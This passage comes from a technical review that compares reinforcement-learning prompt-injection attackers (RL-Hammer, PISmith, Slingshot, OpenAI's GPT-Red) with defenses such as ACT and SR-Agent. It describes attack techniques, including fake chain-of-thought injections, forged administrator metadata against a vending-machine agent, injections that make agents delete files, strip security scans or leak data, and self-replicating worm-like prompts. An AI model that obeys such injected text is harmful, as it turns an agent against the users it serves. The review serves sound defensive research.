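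The counts are also hard to interpret as transfer. If Chen and colleagues tried the best version on all 949 pairings, 70 successes would be a rate of 7.4%, far below the 24% that a nearly identical template achieves on Gemini without any suffix. The suffix may make the template worse, but more likely the table counts only the pairings where a training run ended up with that suffix. In that case, the table shows how often the suffix recurred, but not how well it works on pairings it wasn't trained on.

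### New tasks on the same model

PISmith provides a cleaner test of transfer between tasks, because the target model stays the same. The attacker that Yin and colleagues trained on 100 question-answering examples against Meta-SecAlign-8B had an ASR@1 of 0.94 on that task and averaged 0.86 on the 12 other text benchmarks. RL-Hammer's ASR@1 fell from 0.78 to 0.46 in the same comparison.

PISmith did about as well on similar tasks, such as summarizing short texts or answering questions from retrieved passages. It also reached 0.89 on code completion and 0.87 on finding a passage in a long document, two tasks that look quite different from its training task. Its weakest result was 0.61 on HotpotQA-Long, where the user asks for only the answer. An agent that obeys this instruction has little room to add a phishing link or a product recommendation.

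The injection goals were more familiar to the attacker than the tasks were. All 13 benchmarks use the same four kinds of goal, and the attacker's prompt supplies the basic strategy. PISmith's results are therefore good evidence that a learned attack can work in new documents and under new user requests, but weaker evidence that it can work with new kinds of goals.

Transfer was weaker on agent tasks when the target model was strong. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin and colleagues trained only on AgentDyn's GitHub tasks and tested on all three of its domains. The table shows ASR@1.

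| Last training target, also tested | GitHub | Daily life | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 75.7% | 74.4% | 47.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 29.2% | 17.9% | 7.9% |

On GPT-5.6-Luna, the attacker did almost as well on daily-life tasks as on the GitHub tasks it had trained on. On GPT-5.6-Terra, its success rate fell by more than a third on daily-life tasks and by nearly three-quarters on shopping tasks. Shopping may simply be the hardest domain to attack. Training another attacker on shopping tasks would show how much of the drop comes from the tasks being unfamiliar.

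### New agent software

There is much less evidence on transfer to new frameworks, which is the kind that someone attacking a product built on a public model would need most. The attacker trained on AgentDyn also succeeded in all four AgentDojo environments, but AgentDyn is built on AgentDojo, so they share most of their software. RL-Hammer's matrix includes two formats for giving a model its tools, but the model changes along with the format, so the results don't isolate the format's effect.

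A proper test would keep the model and the injection goals fixed and change the system prompt, the tool names and how the software presents the tools' output. None of these papers reports such a test. OpenAI has tested its attacker, GPT-Red, in environments held out from training.

### An attacker that talks to the agent

In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) trained an attacker called Slingshot that converses with a tool-using agent instead of planting text. Slingshot tries to get the agent to use its tools in ways it would normally refuse, such as revealing a customer's passport number. The attacker might be another company's agent trying to schedule a meeting.

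Slingshot is closer to a jailbreak than to an injection, because an agent that is supposed to deal with outsiders has to decide which of their requests are acceptable. It can't ignore them all, whereas a developer can train a model to ignore every instruction in an email or a web page.

Nellessen and Kachman trained Slingshot against Qwen2.5-32B and tested it on 41 new tasks adapted from AgentDojo. The table compares Slingshot with the same attacker before training, using whichever of two prompts worked better.

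| Tested on | Untrained attacker | Slingshot |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (training target) | 1.7% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 56.0% |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 20.0% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.1% | 19.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.4% | 14.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.6% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Slingshot succeeded 56.0% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the untrained attacker already succeeded 40.7% of the time. Nellessen and Kachman had chosen test tasks that Qwen2.5-32B, the training target, almost always refused, and Gemini was much more willing to do them. Training therefore raised the success rate by 65 percentage points on Qwen and only 15 on Gemini. On GPT-5-nano and Claude 3 Haiku, Slingshot did slightly worse than the untrained attacker, and the agents refused at least 99% of the time.

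Model family predicted transfer no better for Slingshot than it did in RL-Hammer's matrix. Slingshot did worse against the 14- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 than against DeepSeek V3.1 or Gemini.

Meta-SecAlign-8B's defense against injection depends on separating untrusted data from the user's instructions. Nellessen and Kachman put Slingshot's messages where the user's instructions normally go, so their result on this model doesn't measure how well it resists injection. They point out that it was easier to attack than the undefended Llama model it was built from, and suggest that training against injection may have weakened its other safeguards. The untrained attacker also did much better on Meta-SecAlign-8B than on the Llama model (20.0% against 0.6%), so Meta-SecAlign-8B seems to refuse fewer harmful requests in general.

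Slingshot learned to send short, forceful commands that read like instructions to a machine, although Nellessen and Kachman had expected it to learn to persuade the agent over several messages. An attacker limited to one message did nearly as well in training as one allowed three, with peak success rates of 73.1% and 77.4%. A single message like this could be planted in an email or a web page, but Nellessen and Kachman didn't test whether it would work there.

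## Developers' own attackers: self-play training and live tests

A developer can train an attacker directly against its own agent instead of training on a substitute and hoping the attacks transfer. It can query the real model as often as it likes without getting banned, and it can read records of the model's reasoning that outsiders never see. OpenAI described one such attacker, for its Atlas browser, in December 2025 and a more general one, GPT-Red, in July 2026.

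### The Atlas attacker

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent mode, in which a model views pages, clicks and types for the user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model that OpenAI built from a frontier language model and trained with reinforcement learning to hijack this agent.

While reasoning about an attack, the attacker can send a draft injection to a simulator, which runs the browser agent as if it had come across the injection and returns a full trace of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises and retests the draft, often several times, before submitting a final version. RL-Hammer's attacker receives feedback only on whether its injection worked. OpenAI doesn't show its models' full reasoning to users, so an outside attacker couldn't get the full trace from the real product.

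Testing drafts could help with sparse reward if seeing why one draft failed makes the next one better. Without that feedback, it has no advantage over sampling more single drafts with the same number of queries. Suppose each draft has a 1% chance of working, and the attacker tests ten drafts and submits one that worked. A rollout then succeeds almost 10% of the time, and 55% of groups of eight rollouts contain both successes and failures, compared with 7.7% if each rollout is a single draft. A group of 80 single drafts would also give 55%, using the same number of queries.

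According to OpenAI, the attacker could steer the agent through harmful workflows of tens or hundreds of steps. Most earlier automated red-teaming had elicited a particular phrase or a single tool call. In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker plants an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email and sends the user's resignation to the CEO instead. Some of the attacker's strategies hadn't appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports.

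OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against these attacks, released it to all Atlas users and strengthened the safeguards around it. It published no success rates from before or after these changes. The demonstration shows that the attacker found at least one serious failure, but not how common such failures were or how much the retraining helped. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will never be fully solved. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) reports that outside experts see the risk as inherent to such agents rather than a defect.

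### One round of self-play

GPT-Red attacks many kinds of agents, and OpenAI trains defender models alongside it. OpenAI built it from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. The team included Eric Wallace, Yuxin Wen and Milad Nasr, who led the papers on the instruction hierarchy, RL-Hammer and *The Attacker Moves Second*, respectively.

In each round described in the *GPT-Red* preprint, the training code picks a defender model and an ordinary task, such as writing a PDF agenda for a children's sports camp. It then picks a point where outside text reaches the defender, often the result of a tool call. It also gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender send an API key to an outside address or delete a directory. The attacker usually sees the user's latest message and the original text that its injection will alter or replace.

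The attacker has a terminal for saving drafts as files and a tool for running a draft on the defender. The tool can return the defender's actions, comments from judge models, and the probabilities the defender gave to its words. The preprint calls this black-box access, but in Nasr and colleagues' terms it is black-box access with logits.

GPT-Red also learned to write code that tests many drafts at once. In one example, it ran five versions of a message five times each. Four versions worked every time, and the fifth worked once. In another, it found a secret PIN by asking a series of questions that narrowed the possibilities.

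Once the attacker submits its injection, the code discards the test runs, checks that the injection is valid, and inserts it. The defender then continues its task from that point. Reinforcement learning updates both models according to the result.

The attacker earns a reward if a valid injection achieves its goal. The defender has to ignore the injection and finish the user's task. If it ignores the injection but fails the task, neither side should earn the full reward. This stops the defender from learning to resist every attack by simply refusing everything.

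An academic method from 2025, Self-RedTeam, also trains attacker and defender together, but for jailbreaks. A single model plays both roles in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Its developers proved that if the game reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing strategy, the defender will respond safely to any prompt. The proof doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium, and it doesn't apply directly to GPT-Red, whose rewards aren't zero-sum. OpenAI says it advanced on such work mainly through scale, using far more environments and attack goals.

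### What counts as a valid attack

GPT-Red can change only one tool response or a small set of unprivileged files. For example, it can rewrite a search result but can't change how the search tool works or edit AGENTS.md, a file where users leave standing instructions for a coding agent. Some tasks also limit the injection's length or require it to match the format of the tool's normal output.

Ordinary code and language models enforce these rules, and an invalid attack gets no reward even if it works. Without the rules, the attacker could learn to succeed by editing things that no outsider could change. OpenAI says it inspected the checks and found them highly effective, but it doesn't give an error rate.

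Most of the indirect-injection environments are tasks OpenAI already used to train its models, with an attack added. They cover web research, email and calendars, functions defined by outside developers, and coding. In some, the attacker has to plant an image, such as a coffee receipt with a malicious web address on it. Beutel and colleagues noted in 2024 that indirect injection was hard to automate because no single grader covers everything an attacker might want. Each of GPT-Red's environments has its own success check, so GPT-Red doesn't need a single grader for all of them.

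GPT-Red also trains on jailbreaks and on direct injections, in which the attacker writes a message that tries to make the model break a higher-ranking instruction. Some successes on direct injections have little to do with hijacking, so the success rates may also include grading quirks and ordinary mistakes. In one case, the system message banned symbols and pictograms, so the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grader counted the Chinese characters as a violation. OpenAI says its attackers commonly exploit ambiguous rules like this one. In another case, the attacker asked for data nested 50 levels deep, because models tend to lose count of the brackets.

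### Keeping the attacks varied

When OpenAI first tried self-play with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, much as RL-Hammer's attackers do. OpenAI then trained against many defenders, including some highly robust to different types of attacks.

To see why this should help, suppose one pattern beats only defender A, another beats only defender B, and each defender appears in half the rounds. An attacker that always uses the same pattern wins half the time, while one that tests both patterns and submits the better one can win nearly every round. Without querying the defender, the attacker couldn't tell A from B and would have no reason to keep both patterns.

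OpenAI tested this by training an early version of GPT-Red against nine defenders with frozen weights. It then tried the attacks found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, which OpenAI takes as evidence that the attacker had tailored them to each defender's weaknesses. Some of the failures could be due to chance, since an attack that worked once might fail on a rerun even against the same defender.

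This experiment concerns variety between defenders, but a developer also needs varied attacks on one defender, because retraining on repetitive attacks can leave other weaknesses in place. OpenAI judges this variety by reading samples and reports strong diversity even within a single environment. Reading the attacks is a sensible check, because RL-Hammer's attacker easily fooled the automatic measures, but it doesn't give a number that others can compare.

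### Compute and ablations

OpenAI says the final run used about as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models. It calls this the largest documented safety training run for a language model, but doesn't say how much compute it used.

The main ablations are much smaller and use only direct injections. The attacker is an internal model that OpenAI had trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, and the defenders are models from the GPT-5 series.

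OpenAI ran an ablation to test whether feedback on drafts helps the attacker. It gave an untrained attacker a fixed number of queries to the defender. The attacker succeeded more often when it could revise one attack in response to the defender's replies than when it made independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. The feedback therefore seems to improve later drafts rather than just give the attacker more chances.

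In another ablation, defenders trained by self-play became robust faster and ended up more robust than those trained against frozen attackers, whether or not the frozen attackers could test their drafts.

Self-play also seems to produce better attackers. Attackers from late in training were better at beating nearly every version of the defender, including the early ones, so they hadn't forgotten old attacks while learning new ones. OpenAI also trained an attacker against a fixed defender. That attacker did better against the defender it trained on but worse against others, and was more likely to collapse onto one strategy. The preprint describes this last result without showing the data.

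During self-play, the attacker's success rate drops when the defender learns to resist a strategy, then recovers when the attacker finds another one. Plain attempts to override previous instructions appear early, and more complex attacks appear later. The attacker therefore faces gradually harder targets, as in Yin and colleagues' training sequence, and this may help with sparse reward.

A later discovery was the fake chain-of-thought attack, in which the injected text imitates the target's private reasoning. The target then treats the attacker's plan as something it has already decided to do. OpenAI notes that Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell independently found this type of attack at about the same time.

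### GPT-Red against human red-teamers

OpenAI's best-known result comes from attacking GPT-5.1 in an internal copy of the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* In its announcement, also titled *GPT-Red*, OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%.

GPT-Red and the human attackers didn't have the same access. GPT-Red could test drafts on GPT-5.1 and revise them before submitting an attack. The human results appear to come from attacks already in the competition's dataset, since OpenAI replaced each human-written attack with one written by a model. OpenAI doesn't report matching the number of attempts between the two.

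Extra attempts could explain much of the gap. If every human attempt had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one of 13 attempts would succeed 84% of the time. In practice, humans would probably need more than 13 attempts to reach that rate, because some scenarios are harder than others.

The results for GPT-5.5 help separate the effect of training from the effect of access to the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it couldn't query the target, and much better when it could test its drafts. GPT-Red did better still. It also succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 when both had made the same number of test calls, which is good evidence that training improved the attacker. The comparison with humans is weaker evidence, and OpenAI cautions that GPT-Red isn't better than people in every respect, since people may think of scenarios or types of attack that it misses.

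The competition's scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training, so the result shows some ability to handle new situations. However, OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a range of its past models up to GPT-5.5, which could well include the target, GPT-5.1.

### The vending machine and the coding agent

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a working product. Vendy, an agent built by the company Andon Labs, runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. OpenAI gave GPT-Red three goals:

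- cut the price of an expensive item to the $0.50 minimum
- order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50
- cancel another customer's order

GPT-Red first attacked a simulation, where it could see the agent's tool calls, and then attacked the real system, achieving all three goals. The attack used forged metadata to make its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses and says new safeguards are in testing.

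The experiment shows that an attack can carry over from a simulation to a live agent, a result few of the academic papers test for. But the simulation closely mirrored the real system, and an outsider would have to build one without knowing the system's details. Vendy is also supposed to take requests from customers, so the attack resembles Slingshot's conversations with an agent more than an injection hidden in a document. The experiment covered three goals on one system, which is too few to estimate a general success rate.

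The other practical test targeted Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red had to get the agent to leak data in ten scenarios that weren't in GPT-Red's training. The attacker could choose their order and apply what it learned in one to the next. OpenAI ran GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 three times each. They made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to break harder ones.

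This is a fairer comparison than the one with humans, because both attackers used the same software and OpenAI measured their progress against the number of tokens used. The test is still small, with ten scenarios and a small target model.

### What the training did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It reports these failure rates for the finished model:

| Test | Type of injection | GPT-5.6's failure rate |
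|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct attacks | Direct | 0.05% |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | Direct | 4.1% |
| GPT-Red in the copied competition | Indirect | Below 4% |
| Several browsing and developer-tool benchmarks | Indirect | Below 3% |
| Attacks, datasets and a domain held out from training | Indirect | 11% to just under 50% |
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | Indirect | 0%, after correcting one grading error |

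The 0.05% figure has had the most attention, but it covers only direct injections, so it is weak evidence about resistance to instructions hidden in emails and web pages. OpenAI's claim of six times fewer failures than its best model from four months earlier is also about direct injections. A sixfold drop could be from 6% to 1% or from 60% to 10%.

The newer result, below 4%, is more relevant to agents, but it isn't directly comparable with GPT-5.1's 84%, because the 84% is a share of scenarios and the newer figure is an average over individual attempts. At 4% per attempt, an attacker making ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 34% of the time. That chance would be lower if the successes were concentrated in a few scenarios. A real attacker should also do worse against a deployed product, which has other safeguards that this test left out.

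It's also hard to know how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red. Fake chain-of-thought attacks succeeded 94.8% of the time against GPT-5.1 and 4.1% against GPT-5.6, but the newer model differs in many other ways. The models in between had trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the preprint or GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. Training a copy of GPT-5.6 without GPT-Red's attacks would show how much they contributed, but it would be very expensive. The small self-play ablations come closest to this test.

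OpenAI says the training left the model's general capabilities unaffected and didn't make it refuse more legitimate requests. If so, GPT-5.6 avoided the loss of utility that Yin and colleagues found in the stronger defenses they tested. But OpenAI designed the over-refusal tests itself. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) repeats the claim but doesn't independently confirm it. A demanding test would include tasks where the agent should follow instructions in a document, such as working through a to-do list the user points it to. A model that had learned to ignore all instructions in documents would do well against injections but badly on these tasks.

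### A familiar attacker and a new one

GPT-5.6 may be more vulnerable to a new attacker than its low failure rate against GPT-Red suggests. GPT-Red learned what worked on GPT-5.5 and earlier models, in self-play that didn't include GPT-5.6 as a defender. GPT-5.6 then learned to resist GPT-Red's attacks. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6 itself would be rewarded only for attacks that still worked, so it could learn to exploit weaknesses that GPT-Red rarely tried.

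The same thing happened with Meta-SecAlign, which resisted nearly all template attacks but fell to attackers trained against it. GPT-Red is a far stronger attacker than a template, so training on its attacks should protect a model against a wider range of attacks, but the model may still be vulnerable to a new attacker trained against it.

OpenAI offers several kinds of evidence that the robustness is more general. It ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out one dataset from each type of task and the whole domain of coding agents. GPT-5.6 became more robust on all of these during training, so some of what it learned carried over to attacks and tasks it hadn't trained on.

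But the final failure rates, between 11% and almost 50%, are far above 0.05%. OpenAI chose some of these tests to be especially hard, and the scores include noise from grading errors and ambiguous tasks. The scores measure the defender's success rate, so some failures may be unfinished tasks rather than successful attacks. Even so, these results give a better idea than the 0.05% figure of how much protection remains when the attacks or tasks are unfamiliar.

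The human-written attacks test a different style of attack from GPT-Red's. However, the competition's participants wrote them for earlier models, and nobody revised them after seeing how GPT-5.6 responded. Resisting all of them shows only that GPT-5.6 has no weakness to those particular texts. The same people might still succeed if they could adapt their attacks to it.

OpenAI's direct-injection benchmarks include attacks from other trained attackers, each specialized in one type, such as fake conversations that try to override the system message. These attacks add some variety, but they are also fixed collections. In the copied competition, GPT-Red can adapt its drafts to GPT-5.6's replies, which makes the attack adaptive, but its weights don't change, so it still has the habits it learned from older models.

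The missing experiment is to train an attacker against the finished model. Yin and colleagues did this with considerable success against two other GPT-5.6 models, Luna and Terra. They used a different benchmark from OpenAI's, and it's unclear whether Luna and Terra were trained on GPT-Red's attacks in the same way as GPT-5.6 Sol, the version in OpenAI's announcement. But the results are a strong reason not to assume that OpenAI's low failure rates would hold against a new attacker.

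OpenAI plans to train future versions of GPT-Red against its newer, more robust models, and then to use those versions' attacks on later models. Publishing the next GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 would therefore be useful.

### Injections that copy themselves

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed prompt injections that make an agent copy them into its own output, where another agent might read them. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) dates the discovery to June 27 and compares the attack to a computer worm.

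CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report, quotes OpenAI as saying that for this experiment it added a requirement to GPT-Red's usual goals that the injection make the target repeat it somewhere public. The experiment therefore shows that such injections are possible, but not that attackers tend to find them without being told to.

In the simplest example, an agent answers an email that asks it to quote the whole message in its reply, so the reply carries the same request to the next reader. A fake system warning leads the agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. A third attack is disguised as a summary of the agent's earlier work and gets the agent to remove a security scan from a build script. A longer attack on Slack takes the agent through a series of messages, each pointing to the next, until it sends a colleague recognition tokens and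 reposts the injection.

GPT-Red didn't find all of these attacks. According to CBINEWS, a similar attacker based on GPT-5.4-mini found the email and file attacks, using targets also based on GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.5 running in Codex found the Slack attack, with another GPT-5.5 as the target. So a capable model can apparently find at least some of these attacks without special training as an attacker.

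All of this happened in simulated tool calls, and OpenAI reports no effects outside them. The published examples show only one agent copying an injection, which doesn't establish that it would spread. Suppose each hijacked agent exposes n other agents to a copy, and each of those obeys it with probability p. The number of hijacked agents grows only if n × p is greater than 1. An injection sent in replies to a single person can't spread this way even if it always works, but one posted in a busy Slack channel or a shared code repository could spread with a low success rate. At p = 4%, each hijacked agent would have to expose more than 25 others.

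OpenAI published the finding because it considered this type of attack new. But Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models* describes an earlier laboratory demonstration in which three Israeli researchers wrote prompts that made a model copy the prompts into its output and pass them on to other agents. OpenAI's contribution seems to be showing that an automated attacker can find such prompts for current agents.

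OpenAI now includes self-replication among the goals it gives GPT-Red, and expects future models to resist it better as a result. Limiting what agents can do would also help. Cross suggests requiring a person's approval before an agent sends messages in bulk or overwrites shared files, which would reduce n even if the model were no harder to fool.

### Other developers, and what outsiders can check

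Other developers test their models with adaptive attacks too, but these can come from people or search programs rather than an attacker trained with reinforcement learning. The *GPT-Red* preprint cites Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of using reinforcement learning to train the defender, which is rewarded for resisting attacks. The preprint says the attacks in such training come from human red-teamers, prompted language models or real incidents. It places a 2025 paper on defending Google's Gemini among works that use prompted attackers or train attackers on a narrow range of goals.

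Success rates from different developers are therefore hard to compare. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that targeted attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded more than 30% of the time, yet the same model was the most robust in the public competition. To rank it against GPT-5.6, we would need to run the same attacker on both models with the same number of attempts.

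OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that criminals can't use it. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means that nobody else can reproduce the 84% or the 0.05%, or check how many queries GPT-Red needed. Outsiders also have only OpenAI's account of the Atlas, vending machine and Codex results. The preprint includes some of GPT-Red's attacks, but rerunning a few published attacks on GPT-5.6 would be a weak test, especially since OpenAI may have trained the model on similar ones.

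Outsiders can still attack the released models by training their own attackers through the commercial interface, as Yin and colleagues did, or by running public benchmarks such as AgentDojo. OpenAI's bug bounty program pays for reports of injections that hijack its agents at least half the time. An attack that works on 4% of attempts wouldn't qualify, although it could still succeed many times if someone sent it to thousands of inboxes.

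## Defenses tested by their own authors with a trained attacker

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 with an attacker that had learned on older models. Some academic groups have instead trained a new attacker against their own finished defense. This is a better test, but a low attack success rate (ASR) can still mean either that the defense is strong or that the attacker never learned to attack it. For example, when Chen and colleagues froze AutoInject's weights, its ASR against GPT-5-nano on banking tasks fell by almost half, although the target was the same.

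An agent that can no longer do its job also gets a low ASR. *Heads of Security* reran SecAlign's version of the InjecAgent test and found that 90% to 95% of Meta-SecAlign-70B's replies on 100 held-out cases were unusable. Most just repeated the user's tool call. The test counts every unusable reply as a failed attack, so an ASR should be reported with a utility figure.

### Checking the attacker

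The simplest check is to run the same training against the undefended model. If the attacker fails there too, the problem is the attacker. If it succeeds, the training code works, but the attacker may still be unable to learn from sparse reward. The check doesn't test this, because many attacks on an undefended model succeed from the start.

If the attacker's success rate stays near zero during training, the attacker had almost no successes to learn from. If the rate is still rising when training stops, more compute would probably have produced a stronger attacker. A rate that rises and then levels off is better evidence for the defense, though the attacker may have settled on one mediocre pattern. Training several attackers with different seeds helps rule this out. The highest success rate among them matters more than the average, because a real attacker would use the best one.

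Running a second attack method on the same cases is also useful, because a higher success rate shows that the first attacker missed something. Yin and colleagues found that PISmith succeeded far more often than RL-Hammer against Meta-SecAlign-8B on text tasks, so a developer who ran only RL-Hammer would have badly overestimated that model's robustness.

### Activation Consistency Training

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, from May 2026, defends a model by changing its internal state just before it replies. The researchers take a clean prompt and a copy with an injection added. Both prompts end with the same few formatting tokens, usually about six, which mark the start of the model's turn. Training minimizes

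Σ ‖h(attacked prompt) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

where h is the activation of the model in training, h₀ is that of the original model, and the sum runs over every layer and each of the shared tokens. If the two states match, the model should begin its reply as if the injection weren't there. The match isn't a guarantee, because the model can still look back at the injected text while it writes.

The researchers compare this method, ACT, with Bias-Augmented Consistency Training (BCT). BCT trains the model to answer the attacked prompt with the reasoning and response it originally gave to the clean prompt.

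Each combination of model and defense had its own attacker, trained with a setup based on AutoInject. The attacker, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, writes a suffix meant to make the target begin its reply with a particular word. The attacker's prompt contains four hand-written examples and the best suffix found so far for the same case. After about 19,200 training attempts, the attacker wrote eight suffixes for each of 108 held-out examples and each of the 100 training examples. An example counts as broken if any of its eight suffixes worked.

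In the table, the fixed attacks get one attempt each. For the trained attackers, the first number is the ASR on held-out examples and the second is the ASR on training examples.

| Target | Fixed attacks, ACT | Fixed attacks, BCT | Trained, undefended | Trained, ACT | Trained, BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.2% | 1.0% | 100% / 100% | 63.0% / 73.0% | 80.6% / 92.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 2.5% | 96.3% / 98.0% | 59.3% / 65.0% | 94.4% / 95.0% |
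| Phi-4-reasoning | 34.2% | 17.8% | 90.9% / 94.0% | 49.5% / 50.2% | 42.6% / 42.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.3% | 27.6% | 100% / 100% | 37.0% / 32.0% | 57.4% / 52.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 2.0% | 3.1% | 100% / 100% | 96.3% / 99.0% | 98.1% / 100% |

Neither defense protected Gemma from the trained attackers, even though fixed attacks almost never worked on it. (Another table gives a 100% attack success rate against both defenses on Gemma's held-out examples, but the conclusion is the same.) The held-out and training results are fairly close everywhere, so the attackers' success did not depend much on having seen the examples.

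The best evidence for ACT comes from Qwen3-8B. Attackers trained with the same recipe succeeded on 94.4% of the held-out examples against the BCT model and 59.3% against the ACT model. The BCT result shows that the recipe can produce an attacker that beats a fine-tuned version of this model. ACT made the model harder to attack, but its failure rate was still high.

On GPT-OSS-20B, the attacker trained against ACT seems to have learned very little. It broke 40 of the 108 held-out examples and 32 of the 100 training examples, or 34.6% of all 208. The fixed attacks averaged 39.3% on what appear to be the same 208 examples, with one attempt instead of the trained attacker's eight. The researchers note that on this model BCT did better against fixed attacks and ACT did better against trained ones. They take this as a sign that ACT generalizes better, but the attacker trained against ACT may just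 have been weaker than the one trained against BCT.

Several choices in the setup could have held the attackers back:

- The researchers set the amount of training by checking when rewards leveled off on undefended targets. A defended target may need much more.
- They gave AutoInject's comparison score a weight of zero, because successes became frequent enough without it by about step 200. Without that score, the attacker gets little partial credit for a failed suffix that comes close to working.
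- They kept a KL penalty with a weight of 0.04, four times the weight that had already lowered RL-Hammer's reward.

Success on the undefended models is also a weaker check of the attacker's strength than usual. The researchers report that hand-written suffixes already worked 82% to 88% of the time on the same targets, presumably without a defense, so an attacker could get close to 100% in eight attempts just by imitating its examples.

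The paper's confidence intervals account for the number of test examples but not for how much attackers would differ between training runs. A few more seeds and a longer run on GPT-OSS-20B would help most.

BCT beat ACT under trained attacks only on Phi-4-reasoning, but it also reduced that model's accuracy on ordinary classification tasks from 69.6% to 6.7%, whereas ACT reduced it to 66.8%. On GPT-OSS-20B, ACT reduced accuracy on the same tasks from 88.8% to 72.1%.

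### Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning

In *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) train an agent on its own mistakes. They insert injections into records of successful tool use and sample three actions from the agent at each step, some of which follow the injection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then writes short reasoning that restates the user's goal, identifies the injection, and explains why the correct action is better than the agent's bad ones. The agent learns to produce this reasoning followed by the correct action. Wang and colleagues call the trained agent SR-Agent.

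They tested it with RL-Hammer on the usual 100 InjecAgent test cases. Like Wen and colleagues, they trained each attacker on the defended model and an easier Llama model together, but gave the defended model three times the weight in the reward. They trained for 20 epochs instead of 40, or about 49,600 injections per attacker. Each figure below is the average of two attackers trained with different seeds.

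| Target | Highest ASR (epoch) | ASR after the last epoch | Average of last five epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, undefended | 99.0% (16) | 98.5% | 97.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 69.5% (20) | 69.5% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SR-Agent | 26.5% (13) | 17.5% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, undefended | 68.0% (16) | 59.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, SR-Agent | 21.5% (19) | 17.0% | 16.8% |

The ASR against Meta-SecAlign-8B was at its highest when training stopped. Wen and colleagues reached 98% against this model with 40 epochs, so the 69.5% probably comes from an attacker that was not fully trained. The gap between Meta-SecAlign-8B and SR-Agent is real at 20 epochs, but it is weaker evidence of how either model would do against a fully trained attacker.

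The Llama version of SR-Agent passes more of the checks. The attacker nearly always beat the undefended model, and its ASR against SR-Agent peaked at epoch 13 and then fell, so training doesn't seem to have ended too soon. Sparse reward isn't an obvious explanation either, because if every injection had a 17% chance of success, about 77% of groups of eight would contain both successes and failures. That share would be much lower, though, if a few goals nearly always worked and the rest never did.

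The Qwen result is weaker. The attacker failed on about 40% of cases even without a defense, and its ASR against SR-Agent stayed close to zero for most of training before rising late. The attacker may have only just begun to learn at that point.

In an ablation, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the same attacked records and correct actions but left out the reasoning. RL-Hammer then succeeded 60% of the time, about as often as on the undefended model. When they kept the reasoning but removed the comparison with the agent's own mistakes, it succeeded 65% of the time. The attack recipe therefore works on models very similar to SR-Agent, and the comparison with past mistakes seems to explain SR-Agent's resistance. The final and highest scores for these variants are all whole numbers, which suggests that each variant was tested against one attacker rather than two.

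Wang and colleagues report only the average across the two seeds. An average of 17.5% could come from two similar attackers, or from one that succeeded 35% of the time and one that always failed. They also don't state how many injections the attacker could try per case. If it was one, as in the original RL-Hammer test, an attacker with ten attempts might do considerably better.

They used no second adaptive attack. On AgentDojo, they tested only a fixed template, which succeeded 1.05% of the time against the Qwen version, down from 16.97% without the defense. With SR-Agent's reasoning switched off, the same template succeeded 14.33% of the time, so an attack that disrupts or forges the agent's reasoning, such as OpenAI's fake chain-of-thought attack, would be a good second test.

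When there was no attack, the defense raised the Llama agent's completion rate on AgentDojo tasks from 27.8% to 37.1% but lowered the Qwen agent's from 60.8% to 51.6%.

### Heads of Security

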